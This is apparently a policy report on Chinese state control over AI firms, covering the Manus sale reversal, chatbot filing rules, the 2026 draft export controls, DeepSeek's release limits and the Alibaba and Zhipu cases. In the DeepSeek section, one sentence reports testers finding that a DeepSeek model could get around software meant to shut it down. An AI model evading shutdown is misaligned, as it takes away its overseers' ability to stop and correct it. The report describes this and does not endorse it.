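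The office acted under published rules that took effect in 2021. A foreign investor must file for review before taking control of a Chinese business in sensitive fields such as key technologies and important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that an investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special circumstances. Officials can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to reverse a completed deal. The parties can't appeal, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final.

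The office gave no reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials feared losing technology, data and engineers to an American competitor and saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. TechNode (2026) wrote that the parties had reportedly skipped the required procedures for sending technology and data abroad. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). No Chinese agency is known to have published a finding that Manus broke a rule.

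Geopolitechs points out that many lawyers had expected the Chinese government to use export controls rather than a security review. The review was probably easier to use because officials did not have to prove that a restricted technology had left the country.

### How Beijing reached a company in Singapore

Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, the 2021 rules cover indirect as well as direct investment in China. Zhou writes that regulators consider where a business's technology, staff and data come from, not just where its parent company is registered. A Chinese team had founded Manus and developed much of its technology in China, and TechNode reported that two affiliated companies in Beijing remained active after its move to Singapore. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no company. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as a hint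 that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the corporate structure.

This reading is plausible, but it doesn't show how many ties to China are enough. The two Beijing affiliates may have been essential to the case, or the founders' earlier work in China may have been enough by itself. Chinese engineers who start a company in Singapore can't tell from a one-sentence order whether Beijing would claim the right to block the company's sale.

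The rules also don't explain why the order worked on companies outside China. It probably worked partly because Manus's leaders were in Beijing. The authorities summoned Xiao and other executives, including the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, in March and then kept them from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times, cited in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The Wall Street Journal instead reported that officials advised two executives to stay for the time being but did not formally ban them from leaving. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

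Two newspapers agree that Manus's leaders were not free to travel, but both relied on unnamed sources, and they disagree about whether officials ordered or advised the restriction. The difference may not matter much to someone whom investigators have just summoned. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* added that regulators had assured Manus that its business would be unaffected once it had separated from Meta. The restriction was apparently a way to get the deal reversed.

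### How the owners undid the sale

Meta began unwinding the deal by cutting Manus off from its data systems and telling its own employees to stop using the product. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. They ended up needing partners with more money. In August, 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund would buy Meta's shares for about what Meta had paid, making Tencent the largest shareholder.

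All three buyers had owned shares in Manus before Meta bought it. The price may have been a bargain, because Manus's annual recurring revenue had risen to between $400 million and $500 million by June, although Meta's advertising system had contributed to the growth. Benchmark is not among the reported buyers, so Manus seems to have lost its American venture investor as well as its American owner.

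Officials may have done more than approve this arrangement. 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, cites an unnamed source who said that regulators led the change of shareholders so that Meta could get out, and that Tencent would hold only a minority stake. If the source is right, the state helped choose Manus's new owners. Even if the investors organised the purchase themselves, the plan needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC, so the state directed the deal in either case.

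Meta could give back its shares in Manus more easily than what its engineers had learned. Manus deleted data that certain users had generated since 29 December, after giving them until 23 August to save copies. But *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Meta had already started to build Manus's technology into its chatbots.

By early September, after its sale to Meta collapsed, Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). The company was growing quickly and could still attract investors. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that in October Manus announced it had raised more than US$500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and its existing investors; the figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

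### The instruction to refuse American money

Bloomberg reported on 24 April that the NDRC and other regulators had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. The claim rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Lazarus writes that Meta's purchase of Manus prompted the instruction. The dates are consistent with this, since the report came almost four months after the purchase was announced and three days before the order to reverse it.

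No agency has published such an instruction, and the NDRC has denied imposing a similar requirement. "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," its spokesperson Li Chao said on 22 May, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*.

Li's denial and Bloomberg's report can both be accurate, because Bloomberg described a requirement to get approval for American money, not a ban on all foreign investment. Li also said that foreign investment must not harm China's national security or interests, which is the reason an official would give for withholding approval. The reported instruction is plausible, particularly after the Manus order, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the order, which the NDRC published on its website.

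### Moving a company's legal home to China

Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company abroad, which makes it easier to take foreign money and to list shares outside mainland China. In May The Next Web reported that Moonshot and several other AI start-ups were considering moving their legal homes back to the mainland. It said this was because Beijing had blocked the Manus sale and regulators had signalled that companies incorporated abroad would find it harder to get approval to list in China.

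The second reason goes beyond AI. According to the law firm Withers, China's securities regulator has been pushing domestic companies that want to list in Hong Kong to do so as mainland companies instead of through an offshore parent. Moonshot might therefore move home to prepare for a listing, even if it had no American investors and no plans to sell itself. The Manus order gave it another reason by showing that an offshore parent offers little protection from Chinese regulators.

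Manus may be moving back to China too. The Information reported in June that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing. In October, a Chinese newspaper report on the new funding, *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), named a Beijing company as Manus's parent. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Manus has changed its legal structure.

### American limits on the same money

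American investors already faced restrictions from their own government, so the Chinese instruction added a second barrier:

| | American rule | Chinese instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2025 | April 2026, according to press reports |
| Who must comply | American investors | Chinese companies |
| Scope | Certain investments in chips, quantum technology and some AI systems | American money in new funding rounds |
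| Text | Public Treasury rule | No public text |

The American rule left gaps. Benchmark led Manus's funding round in April 2025, three months after the rule took effect. Manus didn't train its own models, which may have helped the deal comply, but American lawmakers were uneasy about American money in Chinese AI. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests that this unease made it hard for Washington to protest when Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. The Chinese instruction, if Bloomberg described it correctly, closes such gaps on the Chinese side. An American fund that wanted to join Moonshot's $1 billion round in May would have needed to satisfy both governments.

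The labs probably lost little money as a result. Manus raised its $500 million within months, and Chinese investors put far more into DeepSeek. The more serious harm is that a lab with fewer potential foreign investors depends more on domestic ones, which increasingly include the state.

### Intervention without a frontier model

A company can draw state intervention without having a frontier model. Manus had none, yet officials reversed its sale to an American company, reportedly kept its founders in China and had to approve the plan for its new ownership. DeepSeek has faced nothing as drastic, though it has also never tried to sell itself to an American company.

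The timing of the intervention in Manus favours the explanation based on rivalry with the United States over the theory that success brings control. Manus was successful in its own way, but it was already famous in March 2025. Over the next nine months it took American money, moved its headquarters abroad and dismissed staff in China, and no report describes an official attempt to stop it. The known intervention began only after Meta bought it. However, China's recent progress in AI may have made officials more confident about blocking such a large deal.

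The instruction on American capital also fits the rivalry explanation. It reportedly covered both Moonshot, one of the strongest of the six frontier labs, and StepFun, the least prominent. If officials restricted labs according to their success, StepFun should have had more freedom. Moonshot did not get an exemption either, although Angela Zhang's bargaining argument might suggest that a strong lab would. Officials may still approve Moonshot's requests more readily than StepFun's.

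Fortune (2026) offers another explanation for the Manus order, suggesting that Manus may not have been especially strategic and that Beijing acted because the company had so openly tried to shed its Chinese identity by moving to Singapore, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". State television supported this reading by saying the order targeted companies that wash themselves clean before going abroad. According to Wong's *Is China’s Manus block a warning for other AI firms*, the broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian also urged AI companies to "go global when ready".

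The two explanations imply different outcomes for the next sale. If rivalry with the United States matters most, Beijing will probably refuse an American buyer even when the seller asks for permission first. If Beijing objected mainly to Manus leaving without permission, it might allow a sale by a company that stays in China and asks, but would object to one by a company that leaves quietly, even if the buyer were Japanese or European.

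## State control over the release of AI models

Beijing stopped Meta from buying Manus, but a Chinese lab can also send its technology abroad without being sold, by publishing a model's weights, licensing the model to a foreign company or installing it on a customer's servers. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed detailed controls on such transfers. A different agency enforces an older rule on the answers that chatbots give to people inside China.

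### Filing a chatbot with the internet regulator

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required a security assessment before launch. The requirement applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a lab that only does research or serves only foreign customers does not have to file.

To release an AI model, a company applies to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) office in its province. It submits a safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials there try out the model and pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model completes a shorter registration with the local office.

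TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, set out what the assessment should contain until a national standard replaced it in late 2025. Under it, a company had to drop any source of training data if more than 5 percent of it was illegal or harmful. The company also had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. It then had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the finished model, and 90 percent of the answers had to pass. The first category of risk was content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

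The document also required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. A model could not pass by refusing every question about politics, because it could refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which included harmless questions about China's political system and history.

Companies meet these requirements partly by changing the model and partly by adding filters around it. Selecting the training data and correcting the model's answers change the weights, so the effects remain in any downloaded copy. Keyword filters run on the company's servers, so downloaded copies don't include them. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's website saw R1 start to answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre before the text disappeared. People who ran the weights themselves didn't see answers disappear, but they still got evasive or official-sounding ones. That February,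 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove this behaviour, so the changes to the weights can be reversed.

The filing rule predates R1 by about a year and a half and applies to every public chatbot, so it can't have been a response to DeepSeek's success. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to such rules while they were still drafts.

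### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The CAC also investigates services that are already running. In September 2026 it was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA summarised. The regulator had summoned the heads of several leading labs but was focusing on these two.

The inquiry followed a 154-page report in which Anthropic said that competitors were feeding conversations between their own models and users into Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. According to Anthropic, the prompts contained names, email addresses, company information and other confidential data from hundreds of users, in at least twelve languages.

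A lab might do this to collect Claude's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic competes with both companies and has an interest in accusing them, but the CAC evidently took the figures seriously enough to ask questions. It was reportedly concerned that private data had reached a foreign model.

The inquiry suggests that the labs were not simply carrying out a plan the whole government had agreed on. The American agencies could still be right that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, because officials might have known of it without knowing that it involved customers' data. The inquiry is weak evidence on whether success attracts state control, since the CAC may have picked DeepSeek and Moonshot only because Anthropic had named them.

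### The plans of July 2026

Officials considered much harsher limits on releases than the ones they later proposed. On 7 July Reuters reported that they were discussing restrictions on China's most advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that they might make leaking a company's model technology an offence under the National Security Law and restrict the funding of AI start-ups. They also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the officials' talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered unreleased models.

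Later reports said the controls under consideration also covered chips. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says officials asked companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. Another proposal would have tightened oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly of AI agent companies such as Manus.

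The timing offers some support for the view that rivalry with the United States drives the controls. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, and less than four weeks later reports emerged that Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own. But Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, wrote that ministries began preparing the October draft in the first half of the year. They therefore started by 30 June, 18 days after the American order, and may well have started before it. The Manus sale came earlier and is another possible trigger. 荣's article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), says the case did much to turn Beijing's concerns into formal export rules.

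### The draft of 16 October 2026

China's export catalogue covers technologies such as designs, software and manufacturing processes. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained when it revised the catalogue in 2025.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies. Their joint notice, 商务部 (2026), puts 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, and invited comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict 26. The main AI entries are these:

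| | Prohibited | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or above a size or performance threshold |
| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set thresholds |
| Hacking tools | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
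| Hardware | None known | Design of advanced chips, and methods for running clusters of 10,000 or more |

In Chinese law, "core data" is information that bears directly on national security or the foundations of the economy, and "important data" is a broader category. A frontier lab that trains on the public internet would probably have more trouble with the licensing thresholds than with these categories. According to 荣, a language model needs a licence if its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten best in the world. The 10²⁶ threshold also appeared in a January 2025 American rule on exporting model weights, which the US government later abandoned. That rule exempted published weights too.

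Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, and that alone would be enough to bring it under the controls. It isn't clear whose ranking would count, and a lab near tenth place could move in and out of the controls without changing its model.

An agent needs a licence for transfer abroad if it can break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or work with at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each. 荣 expects products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to meet these thresholds. Another entry covers systems that make fast decisions in changing situations and beat 90 percent of humans at standard games. 荣 links this entry to military-civil fusion and suggests it might apply to the software behind game-playing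 AI from Tencent and NetEase.

That entry and the ban on exporting defence agents are the parts of the draft closest to the military. They would stop foreigners from getting certain technologies but would not require any company to develop one for the PLA. The catalogue is mainly a civilian list, and the 2025 notice revising it left technologies with both military and civilian uses to China's separate export-control system.

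Most of the exemptions concern how a technology leaves China. In its published answers on the draft, the commerce ministry said that the controls depend on whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) does not count as such a move, and neither does running a lightweight version on a user's own device. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and for models that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad. Technology already in the public domain would need no licence.

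The ministry described the exemption for online access only for restricted models. It did not say whether a company could offer foreigners online access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data. This may never matter for the main products of the six frontier labs.

The draft is much milder than the plans Reuters described in July. It would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online and let labs keep publishing weights. Chinese chip designers would get automatic licences to have their chips made abroad, although officials had reportedly considered banning this for advanced chips. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries repeatedly adjusted the AI entries and adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

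This fits Angela Zhang's argument that labs can bargain because the state needs what they make. The state broadcaster, which owns the account, has reason to present officials as good listeners, but the changes since July are consistent with what the lawyers said. Those changes don't prove that lobbying worked, since the ministries may never have seriously intended to adopt the July proposals.

### Registration before export

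A temporary duty to register exports began the day the ministries published the draft and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company has to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreigner become its owner or actual controller. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers transfers that were under way on 16 October, which makes it harder to rush a deal through before the final rules.

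The company gives the names of both parties, the destination country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. It has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, which is risky for the staff involved because a breach of the export rules can also lead to an exit ban.

The notice requires registration but does not mention approval. On paper, a company could therefore register the export of a technology that the draft would prohibit, and then export it. Few companies would try this, since registering would show officials which company to contact. Still, registration alone does not amount to state direction as long as the company doesn't need officials' consent. A licence requirement would meet the definition, because officials could refuse the licence.

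Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations and proceeded with open-source releases and foreign licensing, but it did not say which models they had registered. *China won't stop its AI from going global* calls this an "approval", a stronger term than the notice uses. Either way, the procedure was quick for two leading labs. The rule also did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open-weight model, in November, when registration was required.

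### One model, three routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese lab has finished a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained on neither core nor important data, and has not yet published it. A bank in Jakarta wants to use it. The rules depend on how the bank gets access:

| Route | If the draft becomes final | Under the temporary rule |
|---|---|---|
| The bank uses the model online | No export licence | No registration, apparently |
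| The lab publishes the weights and the bank downloads them | Automatic licence for the lab, none for the bank | The lab registers first |
| The lab installs unpublished weights on the bank's servers | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse | The lab registers first |

On the first route, the bank sends its questions to servers in China and gets answers back. The weights stay in China, so no technology moves abroad in the ministry's sense. To serve the bank faster from its own data centre in Singapore, the lab would have to copy the weights there. That would be an export, but the licence would be automatic.

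On the second route, the export happens when the lab publishes the weights. After that, the lab can help the bank install them without an ordinary licence for the model. If the lab trains a private version for the bank, it would probably need a licence for that version.

The third route is the hardest, although it may give the bank the same file as the second. Officials would review the bank, its country and its purpose before the lab could hand over the model. Yet the lab would need only an automatic licence to give the model to everybody, including foreign armies and criminals.

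A published model poses a greater risk of misuse than one on a bank's servers, so the draft's public-domain exemption makes little sense if the main aim is to prevent misuse. It makes more sense if officials mainly want to stop foreign companies from buying or licensing technology that nobody else can get, while Chinese models continue to spread. 荣 points out that ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify for the exemption because Baidu has kept it closed. The draft therefore restricts closed labs more than open ones, though only in dealings with customers who insist on running a model themselves.

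### DeepSeek's plan to withhold models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its strongest models. *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (The News International, 2026) reports that a document on the company's website describes three levels of risk, with stricter safeguards at each level. DeepSeek also plans to test downloadable models without the safety filters that its web service uses, which is sensible because users who download the weights don't have those filters.

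The News International presents the plan as DeepSeek's own and mentions no role for officials. Other evidence shows that DeepSeek knew officials were worried, but not that they influenced the plan. Ministries had been discussing limits on advanced models since at least July, and they justified the October draft partly by the danger of AI-written malicious code. MiniMax had also already reserved some of its model's abilities for selected Chinese institutions.

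The October draft makes open release one of the easiest ways to take a model abroad, which is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek was following the commerce ministry's wishes. DeepSeek also had its own safety reasons for the plan. In October, independent testers had found that one of its models could get around software meant to shut it down, and on the day of the announcement, American companies were urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption after breakthroughs in AI. On this evidence, the plan is a company decision, perhaps with some of what Nye and Sun call proactive alignment.

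The plan could nevertheless increase the state's control over DeepSeek. If the draft becomes final, a top-ten model whose weights DeepSeek withholds will need an ordinary licence before a foreign customer can install it, and the PLA will have to ask DeepSeek for a copy. DeepSeek has so far avoided both situations by publishing its weights.

### Earlier additions to the catalogue

The catalogue's history allows a rough test of the theory that success brings control. If the theory is right, China should add a technology to the catalogue once Chinese companies lead the world in it. Between 2001 and the 2026 draft, the government revised the catalogue four times, in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025.

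In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for recommending content to users based on their data to the list of exports that require a licence. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale. The algorithm was among the best in the world, so the addition fits the theory. But Chinese companies had been good at recommending videos for years, and the timing suggests that the ministries were responding to the prospect of an American buyer.

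The 2023 revision went in the opposite direction, cutting the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. It removed 34, added 4 and changed 37. According to 段, 鲁 and colleagues' *因时而变* (2024), a note from the law firm Han Kun, the changes were good news for the foreign business of internet, AI, solar and biomedical companies. Chinese companies already dominated solar manufacturing, so leading an industry was not enough to bring tighter controls. High-performance drones, which have military uses, did face stricter limits.

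In July 2025 the ministries added methods for making battery cathode materials, another field in which China is far ahead, to the catalog of technologies subject to export controls. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that they removed three entries at the same time, including one on traditional Chinese architecture.

The solar entries in the 2026 draft also fit the leadership theory, since they include a ban on exporting methods for making perovskite solar cells, in which Chinese companies lead globally, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China's position in AI is more mixed. Western companies still make the best models overall, while Chinese companies dominate the rankings of open-weight models, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The draft would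 generally let labs keep exporting open-weight models, where they lead, but would require ordinary licences for some transfers of closed models, where they are behind.

Chinese commentary presents the country's technological success as an important reason for the export controls. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that managing technology exports had become a new problem because China was nearing the front in more and more fields. The licensing thresholds support this reading, since a model in the world's top ten needs a licence and a weak one may not. The commerce ministry also promised to remove technologies from the control list once they are no longer advanced. However, any sensible control list would mostly cover technologies in which the country is strong, because restricting exports of a technology that everyone else already has would be pointless.

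The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study in which Chinese researchers used patent records and expert reviews to choose 63 technologies for possible controls against the United States and its allies. The study is not government policy. The researchers looked for fields in which China might have an advantage, and their reason for drawing up the list was China's conflict with Washington.

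Chips are the clearest exception in the 2026 draft to the theory that China controls exports of technologies in which it leads. 荣 writes that the controls cover designs for chips made with processes of 14 nanometres or smaller, a low threshold that includes the main work of Huawei and Cambricon. Chinese chipmakers trail their American competitors, and many of the covered designs are far from the best in the world. According to 荣, the entry is meant to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures, while finished chips could still be exported freely.

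## Alibaba and Zhipu compared with DeepSeek

DeepSeek took state money after it became famous, but the state became involved earlier with two other frontier labs. Regulators punished Alibaba about two years before it launched its Qwen models, and state funds bought shares in Zhipu while its models were still well behind the best. Both cases fit poorly with the theory that success at the frontier brings state control.

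### Alibaba's punishment and return to favour

In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese regulators were stifling innovation. Ant, the payments company he controlled, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019, for making merchants choose between its shopping sites and its competitors'.

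Officials had ordinary regulatory reasons to act. Ant had arranged about 2 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. Competition authorities in other countries also punish exclusive dealing. But regulators had already approved the listing when Ma gave his speech, so stopping it ten days later looks like a response to Ma as well as to Ant's loans.

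China's sovereign wealth fund took a stake in Alibaba in 2012, when it helped finance Alibaba's purchase of its own shares from the American company Yahoo. A much smaller stake attracted more attention. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the internet regulator had bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. This stake resembled the golden shares in ByteDance and Weibo and was probably meant to influence online content. There is no sign that it gives officials a say over the Qwen team, which works in a different part of the group.

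Alibaba's return to favour was gradual. Regulators ended their long overhaul of Ant with a fine of about $1 billion in July 2023. In August 2024 the market regulator announced that Alibaba had completed three years of supervised "rectification". Ma attended Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025.

The thaw began too early for Qwen to have caused it, and a weak economy is a better explanation. Alibaba launched the first version of Qwen in April 2023, and it was not yet close to the best American models when regulators settled with Ant that July. By September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, it was one of the strongest open-weight families in the world. DeepSeek built several of the smaller versions of R1 on it. Qwen probably made Alibaba more welcome later on.

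Alibaba fits a broad version of the success theory, because it was among China's most valuable companies when officials cracked down on it. But its success then was in shopping and payments. When it later succeeded in AI, officials were easing pressure on its main business. About a year and a half after Qwen2.5, they reportedly began requiring some of Alibaba's AI staff to get permission to travel, so they can evidently loosen one kind of control over a company while tightening another.

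### The White House memo

A White House national security memo alleged that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets, the Financial Times reported on 15 November 2025. According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), the memo also alleged that Alibaba gives customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records to the authorities and the PLA. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false". Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) adds that the memo did not specify the alleged targets.

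Without those details, it is hard to say what kind of relationship the memo alleged. "Technical support" could mean that Alibaba's cloud business rented servers to a PLA hacking unit as a customer, perhaps without knowing who it was, or that Alibaba engineers did military work by helping such a unit break into an American network.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, treated the report as confirmation of what he already believed. In the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2025), he argued that Alibaba has to hand over customer data and information about software flaws or face serious consequences, "just like Jack Ma did". Ma is a poor example, because his troubles followed a speech about financial regulation, and there is no evidence that he had refused to hand over data. Still, an executive who remembers what happened to Ma might be less willing to refuse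 an official's request.

Another episode better supports Moolenaar's point about software flaws. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. This was quite heavy-handed state direction by a civilian ministry. It also shows that Alibaba's staff did not automatically go to the government first.

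### The Pentagon's list

Before the memo became public, the Pentagon had separately concluded that Alibaba belonged on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The deputy defence secretary told Congress this on 7 October 2025, and also named Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). About three weeks later, President Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. The Pentagon added the companies to the list on 13 February 2026 but withdrew the new version within minutes, without explanation (Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026)). It finally listed them on 8 June.

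Eight months passed between the conclusion and the listing, probably because of diplomacy. The date the US government lists a company is poor evidence of when its military ties began, or of whether they grew after its models improved.

The published reasons for designating Alibaba are far narrower than the memo's allegations. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba's two-sentence entry describes the company as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies, and as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with MIIT. The entry does not mention the PLA, customer data or operations against American targets. Baidu's entry gives the same two grounds. The entries for some other companies, including the genomics company BGI and the drone maker JOUAV, do allege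 a tie to the PLA.

The Pentagon has to publish only the unclassified part of its list, so it may know more about Alibaba than it has disclosed. But the published standard is very broad. For several smaller companies, the Pentagon treats the industry ministry's "Little Giant" label, an award for promising specialist firms, as evidence of support for the defence industry. A company can therefore be listed as a military company because of an award from a civilian ministry. The list also includes CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom, all investors in DeepSeek.

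Alibaba sued the US Defense Department within weeks. Tang (2026) reports in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that the company says it has an independent board, no relationship with SASAC and no military certificate or licence. Alibaba argues in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company in China, including American ones, has to deal with the industry ministry. This is a strong reply to the stated grounds but a weaker one to the memo, because a cloud company could help the PLA without a weapons licence.

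The risk-data company Kharon found a more concrete military connection, although the Pentagon has not cited it. In 2015 Alibaba and the state arms maker Norinco founded Qianxun Spatial Intelligence, which provides very precise satellite positioning. *Why Did the U.S. Label Alibaba as a Chinese Military Company?* (Liao and Bacic, 2026) reports that an Alibaba investment vehicle gave up its 50 percent stake in 2018, but two executives tied to Alibaba still own about 45 percent. Norinco holds 32 percent. Qianxun built a network of ground stations that makes China's BeiDou satellite system more accurate, and it shares two drone patents with Norinco.

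Ordinary phones and cars use BeiDou, as does the PLA, and a venture in satellite positioning is weak evidence about Qwen. The venture does show that Alibaba was willing to go into business with an arms maker eight years before it had a language model. No comparable venture is known for DeepSeek or Zhipu.

Alibaba remains on the list. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against a related law that barred the Pentagon from giving contracts to companies whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists after the listing, a source told Baptista and Chen (2026) in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The court will decide separately whether to remove Alibaba from the list, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*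 (2026). An analyst quoted there thinks neither the lobbying ban nor the injunction has much effect on Alibaba's business, because its US presence is so small. Starting in 2027, a wider restriction will bar the Pentagon from buying listed companies' products even through third parties, Baptista and Chen report.

Other companies' cases suggest that Alibaba has a reasonable chance in court. In August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the drone maker DJI's challenge, after finding merit in its argument that the unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. The same month a judge blocked the listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec, although the case against WuXi appeared stronger because the Pentagon had alleged an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

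Success may have drawn Washington's attention more clearly than Beijing's. A few days after the Financial Times report, Trivium China (2025) noted that Alibaba had mostly avoided being a main target of American controls and suggested that its success with models might change that. American officials worried that companies worldwide were adopting Chinese open models, and Qwen was among the most popular. But Baidu and BYD joined the list on the same day, though neither leads in open models.

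### Zhipu's origins and state investors

Zhipu has been close to the state from the start. Two Tsinghua University professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded it in 2019, and the university incubated it. Caproasia reports that Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, control the company, and lists Alibaba, Ant, Tencent and Xiaomi among the investors.

State money reached Zhipu by 2023, when a fund with capital from the national social security system took part in a funding round. An AI fund set up by the city of Beijing invested in 2024, as did a development company owned by the city's Haidian district, where Zhipu has its offices. In March 2025 state-owned investors from Hangzhou put in about 1 billion yuan, those from Zhuhai 500 million and those from Chengdu 300 million. The first state stake may date from Zhipu's founding, if an early holding by Tsinghua's own companies counts as state ownership.

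Before these investments, in August 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B, an open Chinese-English model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, and GPT-4 came out seven months later. Zhipu did not come close to the world's best models until mid-2025, when it released GLM-4.5. The state funds that invested in 2023 and 2024 were therefore betting on a promising university spin-off, as many private investors were.

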